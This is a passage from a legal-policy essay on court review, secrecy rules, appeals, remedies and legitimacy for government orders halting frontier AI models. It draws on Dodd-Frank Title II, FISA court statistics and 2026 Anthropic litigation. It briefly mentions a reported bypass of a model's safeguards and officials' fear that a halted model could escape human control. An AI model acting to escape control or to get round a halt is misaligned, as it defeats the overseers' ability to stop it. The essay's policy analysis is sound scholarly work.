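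Nine days after the Hesai ruling, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these cases to an AI developer in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon had set out its reasons for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a four-page memo, which the company first saw during the lawsuit. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic explained that it cannot reach or change a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Lin concluded that the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked it first. The government also could not cite a need for secrecy, since it had filed its entire record publicly.

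This is the best evidence so far that letting a developer answer can prevent a mistake, but it has limits. Lin accepted that officials may act first in a real emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before the government freezes it. A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic, finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits" under the relevant statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That court's view would matter more in most halt cases, although Anthropic has asked it to reconsider.

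These cases do not settle whether the government can win when its case depends on classified evidence that the other side has not seen. The D.C. Circuit noted in 2010 that it had never had to decide this, because the unclassified evidence had always been enough. In the TikTok case, the government submitted classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not read, but the court avoided the question again by upholding the law on the public record alone. The Supreme Court did the same, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased it had.

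Judges cannot always avoid secret evidence this way. The drone maker DJI is also on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that a trial judge was wrong to rule against DJI on the unclassified record alone. *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026) quotes the appeals court as finding "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's view on one key point. DJI will stay on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. If the reasons for an AI halt were secret, a judge would likewise have to choose between lifting an order that might be justified and relying on evidence the developer could not challenge.

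### Drafting a narrower secrecy rule

The simplest improvement on Title II would be to give the disclosure ban an end date. The ban could expire after 72 hours, or as soon as the halt became public if that came first. Officials might renew it repeatedly, so only a judge should be able to extend it, and only on new evidence that disclosure would still cause harm. If the developer needed a fourth day to fix a flaw that attackers could use, the judge could keep the flaw secret and let everyone discuss the halt.

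A court-ordered ban would fit the First Amendment cases better than an automatic one, because the government would have to justify it each time. But one message to a reporter before the judge rules could make the ban pointless. A statute could cover that period with an automatic 24-hour ban that applied only to officials and the developer's staff. Judges might also approve every request. Requiring written reasons and letting the developer argue against the ban would help, since the developer would often want to speak publicly.

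The secrecy rules need express exemptions for Congress and whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act's reports to congressional committees can already include a classified annex. But if the Secretary abused the halt power, Congress would also need to hear from employees. An exemption could let anyone report to those committees or to an inspector general without permission. This would increase the risk of leaks, because members of Congress and their staff talk to reporters, and the Constitution makes it hard to punish members for what they say in Congress.

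An exemption from prosecution would not protect a whistleblower from being fired. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would let employees report incidents confidentially but omits the job protections in an earlier AI bill. A developer's engineers might be the only people outside the government who know that the government's evidence is wrong, or the only people who know that the company is secretly ignoring the order. The statute should protect them from dismissal in both cases.

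When evidence is classified, the government could give the developer an unclassified summary. In a 2011 case about an Islamic charity in Oregon, a federal appeals court in California held that the government should have considered giving the charity a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. But officials would write the summary, and they might make it too vague to answer, such as "Testing revealed a serious cyber capability." For criminal trials, Congress requires a substitute for classified evidence to give the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense." A halt statute could use that standard and have the judge compare the summary with the original evidence.

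A cleared lawyer could read the original, but normally could not discuss it with the client. That restriction could make the lawyer nearly useless in a dispute over an AI test, because the lawyer would not know to ask whether a suspicious log entry came from a routine backup, something an engineer might see at once. The developer should therefore be allowed to have a few engineers cleared too. If the government refused to clear any of them, the judge could appoint an independent expert, although the expert would know less about the model than the people who built it.

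The court should have to publish its ruling, for example within 30 days. Title II does not expressly require this. The FRONTIER Act's publication rule goes further than Title II and requires the Secretary to explain any redactions (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But the Secretary chooses the redactions, and the rule does not cover provisional orders, so a short, unjustified halt could stay out of the public record.

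A judge should decide what to black out, and the duty to publish should cover refusals as well as approvals. Some rulings would still be published with most of the evidence missing. The statute could require that at least the developer's name, the length of the halt, the legal reasons and the result be public after the 30 days. To keep even those facts secret, the government would have to persuade the judge every 30 days that publishing them would cause serious harm.

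## Appeals, outsiders and repairing a wrongful halt

A company that loses under Title II can appeal, but section 5382, as reproduced on FindLaw, rules out any "stay or injunction pending appeal." A higher court therefore could not pause the seizure, even if the company seemed likely to win.

### An appeal by directors who have lost their company

Only the Secretary and the company can appeal, and the company must act through its board. By then the FDIC has taken over the directors' powers, so Congress wrote an exception that lets the board file the appeal. The exception does not give the board company money for lawyers, so unless the FDIC agreed to pay, the directors or shareholders might have to.

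The board has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. It can also appeal an automatic approval, in which case the appeals judges would be the first to rule on the evidence. The losing side then has 30 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Congress told both courts to expedite these cases but set no deadline, although the trial judge has only 24 hours. Both courts can review only the same two findings as the trial judge.

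The FDIC could transform the company long before an appeal ended. Suppose the judge approves a petition on a Saturday evening. Under section 5390 of the U.S. Code, firms that hold derivatives and similar contracts with the company must wait until 5 p.m. on the next business day, normally Monday, to cancel them because of the seizure. The FDIC therefore has a strong reason to transfer the contracts it wants to preserve to a new owner by then. It can transfer any other asset or debt without anyone's consent. A merger may need another agency's approval, but the antitrust waiting period normally ends after 15 days, when the board would still have two weeks left to file its appeal.

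### What a company could recover if it won

Section 5382 does not specify what happens if the company wins on appeal. The appeals court could presumably cancel the order that authorized the seizure, and the FDIC would then have to return whatever it still held. Buyers would probably keep what they had bought.

Title II also makes it hard to stop the sales during the appeal, because no court may "restrain or affect" the receiver's work except where the title allows it. Courts have read the same words in ordinary bank law very broadly. In August 2009 Bank of America persuaded a judge to stop Colonial Bank from selling certain loans. The next day Alabama regulators put Colonial into receivership, and the FDIC asked the judge to lift the order. In *Bank of America National Ass'n v. Colonial Bank*, the Eleventh Circuit sided with the FDIC, explaining that courts had applied the ban even when a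 receiver broke its own rules.

Money is the remaining remedy, but the formula for calculating it favors the government. Suppose a company owes $200 billion, and its assets are worth $210 billion if it stays in business but only $190 billion in a forced sale. If the seizure was a mistake, the shareholders have lost a stake worth $10 billion. Section 5390(d)(2) limits claims against the FDIC to what each claimant would have received in an ordinary bankruptcy liquidation, so the shareholders could recover nothing and the creditors as a group at most $190 billion. The formula assumes that the company would have gone into liquidation anyway, which a wrongly seized company would dispute.

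The company could instead sue the United States under the Tucker Act, which allows claims for property the government has taken. Title II restricts claims against the FDIC but does not clearly rule out this one, so the Merrills think it may still be available. They expect the government to be the first to raise this claim, arguing that a judge has less reason to interrupt a seizure if money can repair the harm later. They answer that money cannot make up for a seizure the government had no lawful power to carry out.

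### Creditors and shareholders left out of the case

Creditors and shareholders get no notice of the petition and cannot appeal the appointment of a receiver. If the board consents, nobody represents the shareholders.

Title II is open to a due-process objection on creditors' behalf because their claims are property. The Merrills explain that the government must normally send notice to anyone whose property is at stake if it can reasonably find their name and address. A large company's books list most of its creditors, yet Title II makes it a crime to notify them.

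The government would reply that warning thousands of lenders would start a run, and that creditors get a hearing later through the claims process. The FDIC must publish a notice, mail it to the creditors it finds in the company's books, and allow at least 90 days for claims. It has 180 days to decide each claim, and any claim it hasn't decided by then counts as denied. The creditor then has 60 days to sue in the company's home district. A creditor who files on the ninetieth day could therefore get an answer as late as nine months after the notice. Creditors with collateral can ask for a decision within 90 days if waiting would cause them irreparable harm.

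This process lets a judge decide how much the company owed a creditor, but not whether the government should have seized the company. It works reasonably well for a creditor who would have lost the same amount in bankruptcy, but poorly for shareholders of a company that would have survived, because their whole complaint is about the seizure.

The later review that Merrill proposes would fill this gap by letting creditors and shareholders contest the appointment once the seizure was public. The court could limit the receiver to urgent transfers until it ruled. But buyers might offer less for assets, or refuse to buy them, while a court was considering whether to cancel the receivership.

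### State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew

In 2012 a small Texas bank and two advocacy groups sued in the federal court in Washington over several parts of Dodd-Frank. Eleven states, including Texas, Ohio and Michigan, joined the case to challenge Title II. They and their pension funds owned bonds issued by large financial companies. Title II lets the FDIC pay some of a failing company's creditors more than others of the same rank if doing so raises the value of the company's assets or reduces losses. The states feared they would be among the creditors paid less.

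The states argued that this power violated the constitutional requirement of uniform bankruptcy laws, gave officials too much discretion and denied creditors due process. According to Bracewell, the states also objected to the lack of notice to creditors. To show that the law had already harmed them, they claimed that the risk of unequal treatment had lowered the value of their bonds.

The D.C. Circuit never reached those arguments in *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2015). A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a real or imminent injury (standing) and the dispute is ready for a decision (ripeness). Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, found neither. The states would lose money only if the government liquidated a company whose bonds they owned and then paid them less than similar creditors. They had not shown that their bonds had lost any value. Kavanaugh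 added that, if their theory were right, almost any investor could challenge any bankruptcy law before anyone went bankrupt.

The court did let the bank proceed with its separate challenge to the new consumer finance bureau. The bureau already regulated the bank, which was paying to monitor its overseas money transfers under one of the bureau's rules. The court reasoned that a regulated company should not have to break the law to challenge its regulator.

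Only the claims about the bureau went back to the trial court. According to Goodwin's *CFPB Passes One Constitutional Test but Another Looms* (2016), the judge rejected the argument in July 2016 that the improper appointment of the bureau's director had tainted its rules. In February 2018, after the appeals court had upheld the bureau's structure in another lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government in *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2018). The D.C. Circuit affirmed the judgment without a full hearing, according to Manatt's *CFPB News*. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 14 January 2019, according to its docket for *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Mnuchin* (2018). After more than six years of litigation, no court had decided whether Title II is constitutional.

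### A first test during the emergency

Kavanaugh noted that the states could raise their objections if a liquidation ever harmed them, and the government agreed. The first court to consider whether Title II is constitutional may therefore have to do so while a large financial company is collapsing.

The company could defend itself on constitutional grounds, but the judge would have 24 hours to decide a question that scholars have argued over for years. The Merrills suggest that the judge might pause the case for a few days, since the papers would still be secret, but they acknowledge that the judge would then be rewriting the statute before deciding whether it was invalid. Creditors might later ask the court to set aside its own judgment, arguing that the procedure was unconstitutional. The 24-hour limit would not apply to that request, but the FDIC might already have sold the business by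 then.

An AI developer might be able to sue earlier than the states could. If a halt law also required developers to register or maintain a tested shutdown plan, they would have costs from the first day, as the Texas bank did. But a court might let them challenge only those duties and decline to consider the halt power until an order was issued. Congress cannot solve this by inviting early lawsuits, because the requirement of a real injury comes from Article III. It can, however, specify in the statute whether the rest should remain in force if a judge strikes down one part, such as a disclosure ban.

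### Who else depends on a halted model

Stopping a widely used model would affect many people who had no part in the dispute. The court could hear most of them after the order took effect, when doing so would no longer risk tipping off the developer.

| Outsider | What it could lose | When to hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Products built on the model | After the halt begins, through one joint filing |
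| Hospitals and public agencies | Services that people rely on | Within a day or two, if they need an exemption |
| Cloud providers | Revenue, and penalties if they help the developer disobey | Before the halt if they must carry it out, otherwise soon after |
| Investors | Part of the value of their shares | After the halt begins, usually through the developer |

Hospitals have the strongest case for a quick hearing. If doctors use a model to check drug interactions, switching it off could injure patients, and neither the government nor the developer may know which hospitals have a backup. Investors have the weakest case, because the developer has strong reasons to defend their interests, and courts seldom let shareholders sue over harm to their company.

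Cloud providers need more protection than the FRONTIER Act gives them. In the text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, Section 8 also binds anyone who knows about an order and works with the developer to continue the halted activity. A provider that kept a training run going could face the same $10 million daily penalty as the developer. Yet only the developer can request a hearing before the Secretary or apply to have the order lifted. The bill has no rule on which outsiders can sue after a final order, so they would have to rely on the ordinary rules for challenging agency decisions.

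The government's evidence may also come from an outsider. The June 2026 order to Anthropic reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a way around the safeguards on Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, sells it computing power and develops its own AI models. A court should know about such connections before it weighs a company's evidence. Requiring disclosure could discourage companies from reporting dangers, but the court could keep the source's name from the public.

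### Expiry, renewal and an automatic hearing

With an expiry date, a halt cannot continue just because nobody has reconsidered it. However, a model does not become safer when a 90-day order expires, and a developer might wait for the order to end. Letting the government renew the order addresses this, provided it has to justify the renewal.

Allowing renewal only on fresh evidence could end a justified halt. If the model has been switched off for three months, there may be no new evidence about it, and the original test results may still be sound. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of a new finding based on current facts works better, because old evidence can still support that finding. But an official could meet the requirement by copying the old finding and changing the date, so the statute could also require the government to show what it has done since the last order to find out whether the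 danger is real, such as repeating a disputed test under conditions the developer proposed.

A full court hearing should automatically follow a short provisional order. If developers had to request the hearing, one that depends on government contracts might decide not to, and its customers would never learn whether the halt was justified. But a hearing is a waste of time if the developer agrees that its model is dangerous and is already fixing it, so the developer should be able to postpone the hearing. The government should still have to file its evidence with the court.

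### Letting safe uses continue

A partial stay suspends an order for some uses and leaves it in force for the rest. If the government halted a model because criminals were using it to break into computer networks, a judge might let hospitals use a version with no internet access. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to lift any part of an order that is no longer needed. A court can also limit a final order, but the bill restricts stays, so a hospital could not get temporary relief while the case continued.

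The main objection to partial stays is that a safe use may be hard to recognize. A criminal could steal a hospital's password, and judges have little experience of securing AI systems. If officials fear that the model will escape human control, even harmless work gives it an opportunity to do so. Partial stays therefore make most sense when the danger comes from particular users, and the court should ask the government's experts to comment before granting one.

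Partial stays also depend on whether the developer can tell its users apart. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. A developer that had already verified its hospital customers could keep serving them under a partial stay, but verifying users would cost money and reduce their privacy.

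### A ruling after the order has ended

Federal courts normally dismiss a case as moot when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. If a developer challenged a 90-day order and the order ended before the ruling, the government could ask the judge to dismiss the case. Renewing the order would not necessarily prevent dismissal, because the FRONTIER Act treats a renewal as a new final order with its own finding. The developer might have to start a new challenge every three months.

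Courts can already rule on a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur between the same parties but would always end too soon for a ruling. In 2016, the Supreme Court treated even two years as too little time for one. In a 2024 case, the government had removed a man from its No Fly List while he was suing over his placement on it. The justices let his lawsuit continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same reasons. A developer could make a similar argument if officials lifted a halt shortly before a hearing. The government would answer that any future order would concern a different model and different facts.

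Congress cannot abolish mootness, which also comes from Article III, but it could give the developer a small claim that survives the order. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a request for even one dollar can keep a case from becoming moot after a violation of someone's rights has ended. A halt statute could let a developer recover one dollar for an unlawful order, so a judge would have to decide whether the order had been lawful. The objection is that the court and the government's experts could spend weeks on an order that no longer restricts anyone. The judge could reduce that burden by waiting until the emergency was over.

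### Paying for a baseless order

A developer would have trouble recovering its losses under existing law. The Administrative Procedure Act does not provide for damages, and the federal law on negligence claims exempts officials' policy choices. A claim that a temporary halt amounts to taking property would also be difficult, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a ban of almost three years on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not add a right to damages.

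A damages clause would give officials a reason to check their evidence, but it could also make them wait too long to stop a dangerous model. At $100 million a day, a 45-day halt would cost the developer $4.5 billion, and an official might fear being blamed for a bill that size. Federal pesticide law once required the government to compensate manufacturers for stock they could no longer sell after an emergency ban. Congress largely ended those payments in 1988 after they became expensive.

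A narrower clause could limit compensation to direct costs, such as idle computers and staff, and only if the official had no reasonable basis for the order or knew that the evidence was false. The government would owe nothing for an honest mistake. But it would be hard to prove that the official had failed this standard, so many developers with real losses would recover nothing. Customers would be even worse off if only the developer could claim. Letting them all claim would be fairer, but nobody could estimate the cost of halting a model with millions of users.

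## Whether a court's approval would make a halt legitimate

While a halt lasts, the developer has to obey an order it may believe is wrong. A judge's approval is supposed to give it a better reason to obey than the fear of a fine. Whether it would do so depends on what makes an order legitimate. The word has at least three meanings, which the Harvard law professor Richard Fallon distinguished in a 2005 article, *Legitimacy and the Constitution*:

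- An order is legally valid if the official had the power to issue it and followed the required steps.
- It is accepted if the people affected treat it as binding, even if they dislike it.
- It deserves to be obeyed if there are good moral reasons to obey it, for example because it came from a fair procedure and is probably right.

A court can uphold an order that does not deserve to be obeyed. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying in an area from which the Army had excluded Japanese Americans. He had lawyers, and the justices had months to consider his case. Forty years later a federal judge threw out the conviction because the government had withheld intelligence that contradicted its claim of military necessity. A company can also obey an order without accepting the case for it, as Anthropic did when it took its models offline after the June 2026 order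 while disputing the government's reasons.

Court review under Title II is fast, secret and deferential. Similar review of an AI halt would contribute most to the order's legal validity, because a statute can require a judge's approval before the order takes effect. Under Title II, however, the government's petition is also granted if the judge does not rule by the deadline. Review would do little at first to make people accept the halt, since customers and most employees would not know that a judge had ruled. It would make the order more deserving of obedience only if it made mistakes less likely or gave the developer a fair chance to answer.

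### The case for requiring a judge

The argument for a judge's approval runs roughly as follows:

1. An official who wants a halt has to persuade a judge whom the President cannot dismiss.
2. Officials who expect to face a judge check their evidence and drop weak cases.
3. The judge's written reasons leave a record that other people can examine later.
4. A developer that has had a hearing is more likely to comply.
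5. A halt approved by a judge is therefore more likely to be right, and to be accepted, than one ordered by an official alone.

Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the official has to persuade an independent federal judge only that the decision was reasoned, not that the model is dangerous. An automatic approval would also leave no written reasons. Officials plausibly prepare better for a judge, but this is hard to test because nobody sees the cases they drop. There is much more research on whether people comply after a fair hearing.

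### Whether people comply because they were heard

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Researchers interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, about their dealings with the police and courts and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking the law less often. Their opinion of the authorities depended more on whether the procedure seemed fair than on whether they got the result they wanted. Because this was a survey, it can't prove that fair treatment made people more likely to obey the law.

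A laboratory experiment published in 1990 by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley is more relevant to the timing of a hearing. The experimenters gave students a work target. Some students could give their views before the target was set, some only afterward, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, which supports holding a hearing before a halt. But even students who spoke too late rated it fairer than those who never spoke. A hearing that can't change an order might therefore make people more willing to accept the order without giving them any better reason to obey it.

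Field trials of fairer treatment by police have produced mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly chose which of 60 roadside breath-testing operations would use a script that explained the test and invited drivers' views. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, though only about 13 percent of all drivers returned the questionnaire. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford repeated the trial in Scotland and reported in 2015 that the approach had not improved drivers' opinions of the police and had left drivers less satisfied. In a 2017 review, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that nobody had yet established that fairer treatment makes people obey the law.

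Kristina Murphy surveyed 2,292 Australians whom the tax office had pursued over tax-avoidance schemes. Their situation is somewhat closer to that of a company facing a halt, because they stood to lose a lot of money. Those who felt unfairly treated were more inclined to resist. But this was also a survey, and none of these studies looked at large companies with their own lawyers.

A frontier developer's board would probably comply even if it thought the hearing was unfair, since disobeying an order under the FRONTIER Act could cost $10 million a day. Fair treatment might matter more to the engineers who carry out the order, because one of them could quietly continue an experiment or keep a copy of the weights. But few engineers would attend the hearing, and a disclosure ban might prevent the rest from learning of it.

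### The case against: borrowed authority

Merrill's complaint that Title II makes a court "lend its prestige and legitimacy" to an executive decision would still apply even if the Article III objection failed. People trust a judge's approval because they assume the judge had time to hear both sides and consider the whole case. If the statute prevents that, people will trust the approval more than they should.

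The Supreme Court gave a similar warning in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), a challenge to federal sentencing guidelines written by a commission that included judges. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the political branches may not borrow the judiciary's reputation to "cloak their work in the neutral colors of judicial action." But the Court upheld the commission 8 to 1, partly because judges had long experience with sentencing. Under *Mistretta*, then, a halt statute would not be invalid just because it involved a judge, and reviewing an order against one company is closer to ordinary judging than writing guidelines is. The warning applies best to Title II's requirement that a judge authorize a seizure without reviewing most of the reasons for it.

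David Skeel, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a broader criticism to a House committee. *Written Testimony of David A. Skeel, Jr* (Skeel, 2015) sets out three requirements of the rule of law in financial regulation. Legal rules, rather than officials' choices, should settle the main policy questions. The rules should be specific enough to show what is allowed. A company should have a full and fair opportunity to respond before regulators seize it. In his view the Dodd-Frank framework violates all three, although he would amend the law rather than repeal it.

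Skeel also thinks a company could almost never win a challenge to a Title II seizure, because news of a takeover would put even a healthy firm in danger of default. This objection is stronger against review after a seizure than against Title II's secret hearing, which takes place before lenders know about the takeover. The objection does not apply to AI, because announcing a halt does not make a model dangerous.

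Another of Skeel's points does apply to an AI halt. Title II requires the FDIC to liquidate a company, but he argues that under its plan for large firms, the agency would reorganize them instead. A judge's approval of the seizure would not cover that plan. Similarly, an official could get a halt approved because of a security flaw and then refuse to lift it until the developer accepted a government contract. The judge's approval would make the halt look legitimate even though the judge had not approved the demand.

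Gray and Shu, in *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform & Consumer Protection Act of 2010*, go further and describe the limits on judicial review as "suspensions, in effect." That is an exaggeration, because a judge can still refuse a petition. MetLife won its case under the same deferential test, although its judge had more than a year to decide, far longer than Title II allows.

### The surveillance court as a test

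The usual fear is that judges would approve whatever officials filed. Title II has no track record to check this against, so the best available test is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that approves wiretaps and searches in intelligence cases. It normally hears only the government.

For a long time the court refused almost no applications. In 2000 it approved 1,012 and denied none, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table compiled by the privacy group EPIC. The more recent figures in the table below look different. They cover applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches. The 2025 figures come from the Department of Justice (2026), and the 2024 figures from a report by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

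| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |

The court looks stricter in these figures because they include the outcomes of drafts. The government normally has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and a draft it abandons after a warning from the court counts as a denial. In a separate Justice Department count of final applications alone, the court modified eight of 250 electronic-surveillance applications in 2025 and approved surveillance in all of them.

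Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* quotes Judge James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the court, as saying that about 20 percent of applications must be modified before approval, which is close to the 2024 figure. The official figures may understate the judges' influence, because they don't count applications to which the government added facts in answer to a judge's questions. But a court with a 24-hour deadline would not have time for a week of questions about a draft.

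A court may refuse few applications because its judges approve whatever officials file, or because officials expect hard questions and file only strong cases. To find out which, someone has to compare the approved applications with the evidence behind them.

The Justice Department's inspector general did this for Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved four applications to monitor Page. In December 2019 the inspector general found 17 "significant errors or omissions" in them, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ inspector general finds 17 ‘significant errors or omissions’*. He also found that the FBI had adequate grounds to open the wider investigation. The FBI had not told the court, for example, that Page had given another agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer altered an email about this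 and later pleaded guilty. The Justice Department eventually conceded that at least the last two applications had not justified the surveillance.

The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the other 25 had apparent errors or poorly supported facts, as Boasberg explained in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *FBI review indicates Carter Page FISA was especially problematic*. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) is therefore slightly wrong to report errors in all 29. The Justice Department later told the court that only two of the errors were material and that neither invalidated an order. The Page case was therefore unusually bad, but the judges had been relying on applications that officials often failed to check properly.

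More time would probably not have been enough to expose the omissions about Page, because the judges could not see what was missing. Page could have told them about his contacts with the other agency, but he did not know about the applications. A developer at a halt hearing would be much better placed to correct the government, unless the important evidence was classified.

### Lawyers who argue the other side

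Congress has tried to ensure that someone argues against the government in the surveillance court. Since 2015 the court has had to appoint an independent lawyer (an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court") when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. In 2024 Congress extended this rule to the court's reviews of Section 702, a program for monitoring foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person.

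There is some evidence that these independent lawyers influence surveillance decisions. A 2026 report by PCLOB, the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programs, describes a dispute over using Section 702 data to check foreign travelers. The lawyers warned in 2025 that a proposed expansion of the surveillance would expose more information about Americans. The court addressed this concern in its opinion, and the government tightened its limits on sharing the information.

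Still, the lawyers take part in few cases. In 2024, the government filed 352 applications, and the surveillance courts made only seven appointments. The appointment rule might not have helped Page, because the problem in his case was missing facts rather than a new legal question. The choice of lawyer can also be disputed. In 2020, Republicans objected when the court chose David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to assess the FBI's reforms, because he had publicly defended the bureau's handling of the Page applications.

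The 2024 rule now has little to apply to. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, although surveillance can continue under existing court orders until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The 2015 rule remains in force.

### What better review would be worth

The quality of a court's review matters. Suppose officials file 100 halt petitions, 20 of them unfounded. If a judge approved them all, 80 percent of the approved halts would be sound, the same share as among the petitions filed.

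Suppose 80 of every 100 petitions are sound, and the judge refuses a quarter of the unfounded ones and 2 percent of the sound ones. On average, the judge refuses 5 unfounded petitions and 1.6 sound ones, so 78.4 of the 93.4 approved halts, or about 84 percent, are sound. An engineer who knew only that a judge had approved the halt would have little more reason to trust it than if the official had acted alone. If the judge refused three quarters of the unfounded petitions, the sound share would rise to about 94 percent.

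| Unfounded petitions per 100 | Share of them the judge catches | Total petitions refused | Sound share of approved halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 0 | 80% |
| 20 | A quarter | 6.6 | 84% |
| 20 | Three quarters | 16.6 | 94% |
| 2 | A quarter | 2.5 | 98% |

In the last row of the table, officials expect a judge to review their petitions and prepare so carefully that only 2 in 100 are unfounded. The judge refuses very few petitions, yet the approved halts are the most reliable in the table. Officials' care can therefore matter more than the judge's ability to spot unfounded petitions. But officials have less reason to be careful if they know the judge approves three of every four unfounded petitions.

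Review also does harm when the judge refuses a sound petition. With 20 unfounded petitions, the weaker review stops about three unfounded halts for each sound one it blocks, and the stronger review stops about nine. If blocking a sound halt did ten times as much harm as allowing an unfounded one, which is quite possible when the danger is a catastrophe, either kind of review would do more harm than good, ignoring its effect on how officials prepare. A wrong refusal would do less harm if a short halt could begin before the ruling and officials could refile with better evidence.

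### What could add legitimacy in an AI case

A statute passed before the emergency would do the most for legal validity, and it would also meet Skeel's demand for specific rules. When officials have to improvise, people may argue for years about whether they acted lawfully. Skeel notes that a federal court held that the way the Federal Reserve took control of almost 80 percent of AIG in 2008 violated the Federal Reserve Act. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017 because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim, so the question remained unsettled. Even a statute passed early would not be enough if its terms were vague, because a law that let officials halt any "unsafe" model would leave the real decision to them.

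An independent opposing lawyer would be most useful when the developer could not see the evidence or had agreed to the halt. If the developer contested the halt and could see the evidence, its own lawyers would usually argue the case better. Britain uses security-cleared "special advocates" to challenge secret evidence, but they generally cannot consult the person they represent after seeing it. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that this procedure was unfair if the person knew too little about the case to give the advocate useful instructions. The developer would therefore still need an unclassified summary, even with an opposing lawyer. The court should choose the lawyers in advance, because finding one could use up much of a 24-hour deadline.

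Technical advisers would help a judge spot weak evidence, but people would distrust a halt if an adviser had recently worked for a competitor. The statute could exclude anyone who had worked for a frontier developer, or held shares in one, within the past two years. Government scientists would be a poor substitute because the government is a party to the case. Since neutral experts are scarce, the court could allow an adviser with a minor conflict of interest if both sides knew about it and had a chance to object.

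Publication would let people outside the case judge whether the approval deserved their trust, but a duty to publish does not guarantee publication. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court found "major compliance problems" with Section 702, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026). *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government missed the legal deadline for declassifying the opinion that September. EPIC sued for its release on 24 November. If officials could delay publishing a halt ruling in the same way, the halt might end long before the public could read the reasons for it. The court should therefore be able to publish its ruling if officials miss the deadline.

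Congress could also review halts, though it would probably be better at judging how officials used the power than at deciding individual cases. Members would face heavy lobbying from the developer and its rivals, and few could assess a disputed test. Observing the court would help them only if they could use what they learned. The 2024 surveillance law gave certain members the right to attend the surveillance court's proceedings, but PCLOB reports that the Justice Department's rules prevent observers from taking notes and limit what they can discuss with colleagues. Both parties' leaders on the Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the rules in November 2025.

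If the halt power itself expired after, for example, three years, Congress would have to look at how officials had used it and vote on whether to renew it. But the lapse of Section 702 shows that Congress may miss its own deadline, and the halt power could expire just when officials needed it. The statute could keep any current halt in force until that halt's end date, as the surveillance law did for existing court orders, but officials could not halt another dangerous model until Congress renewed the power.
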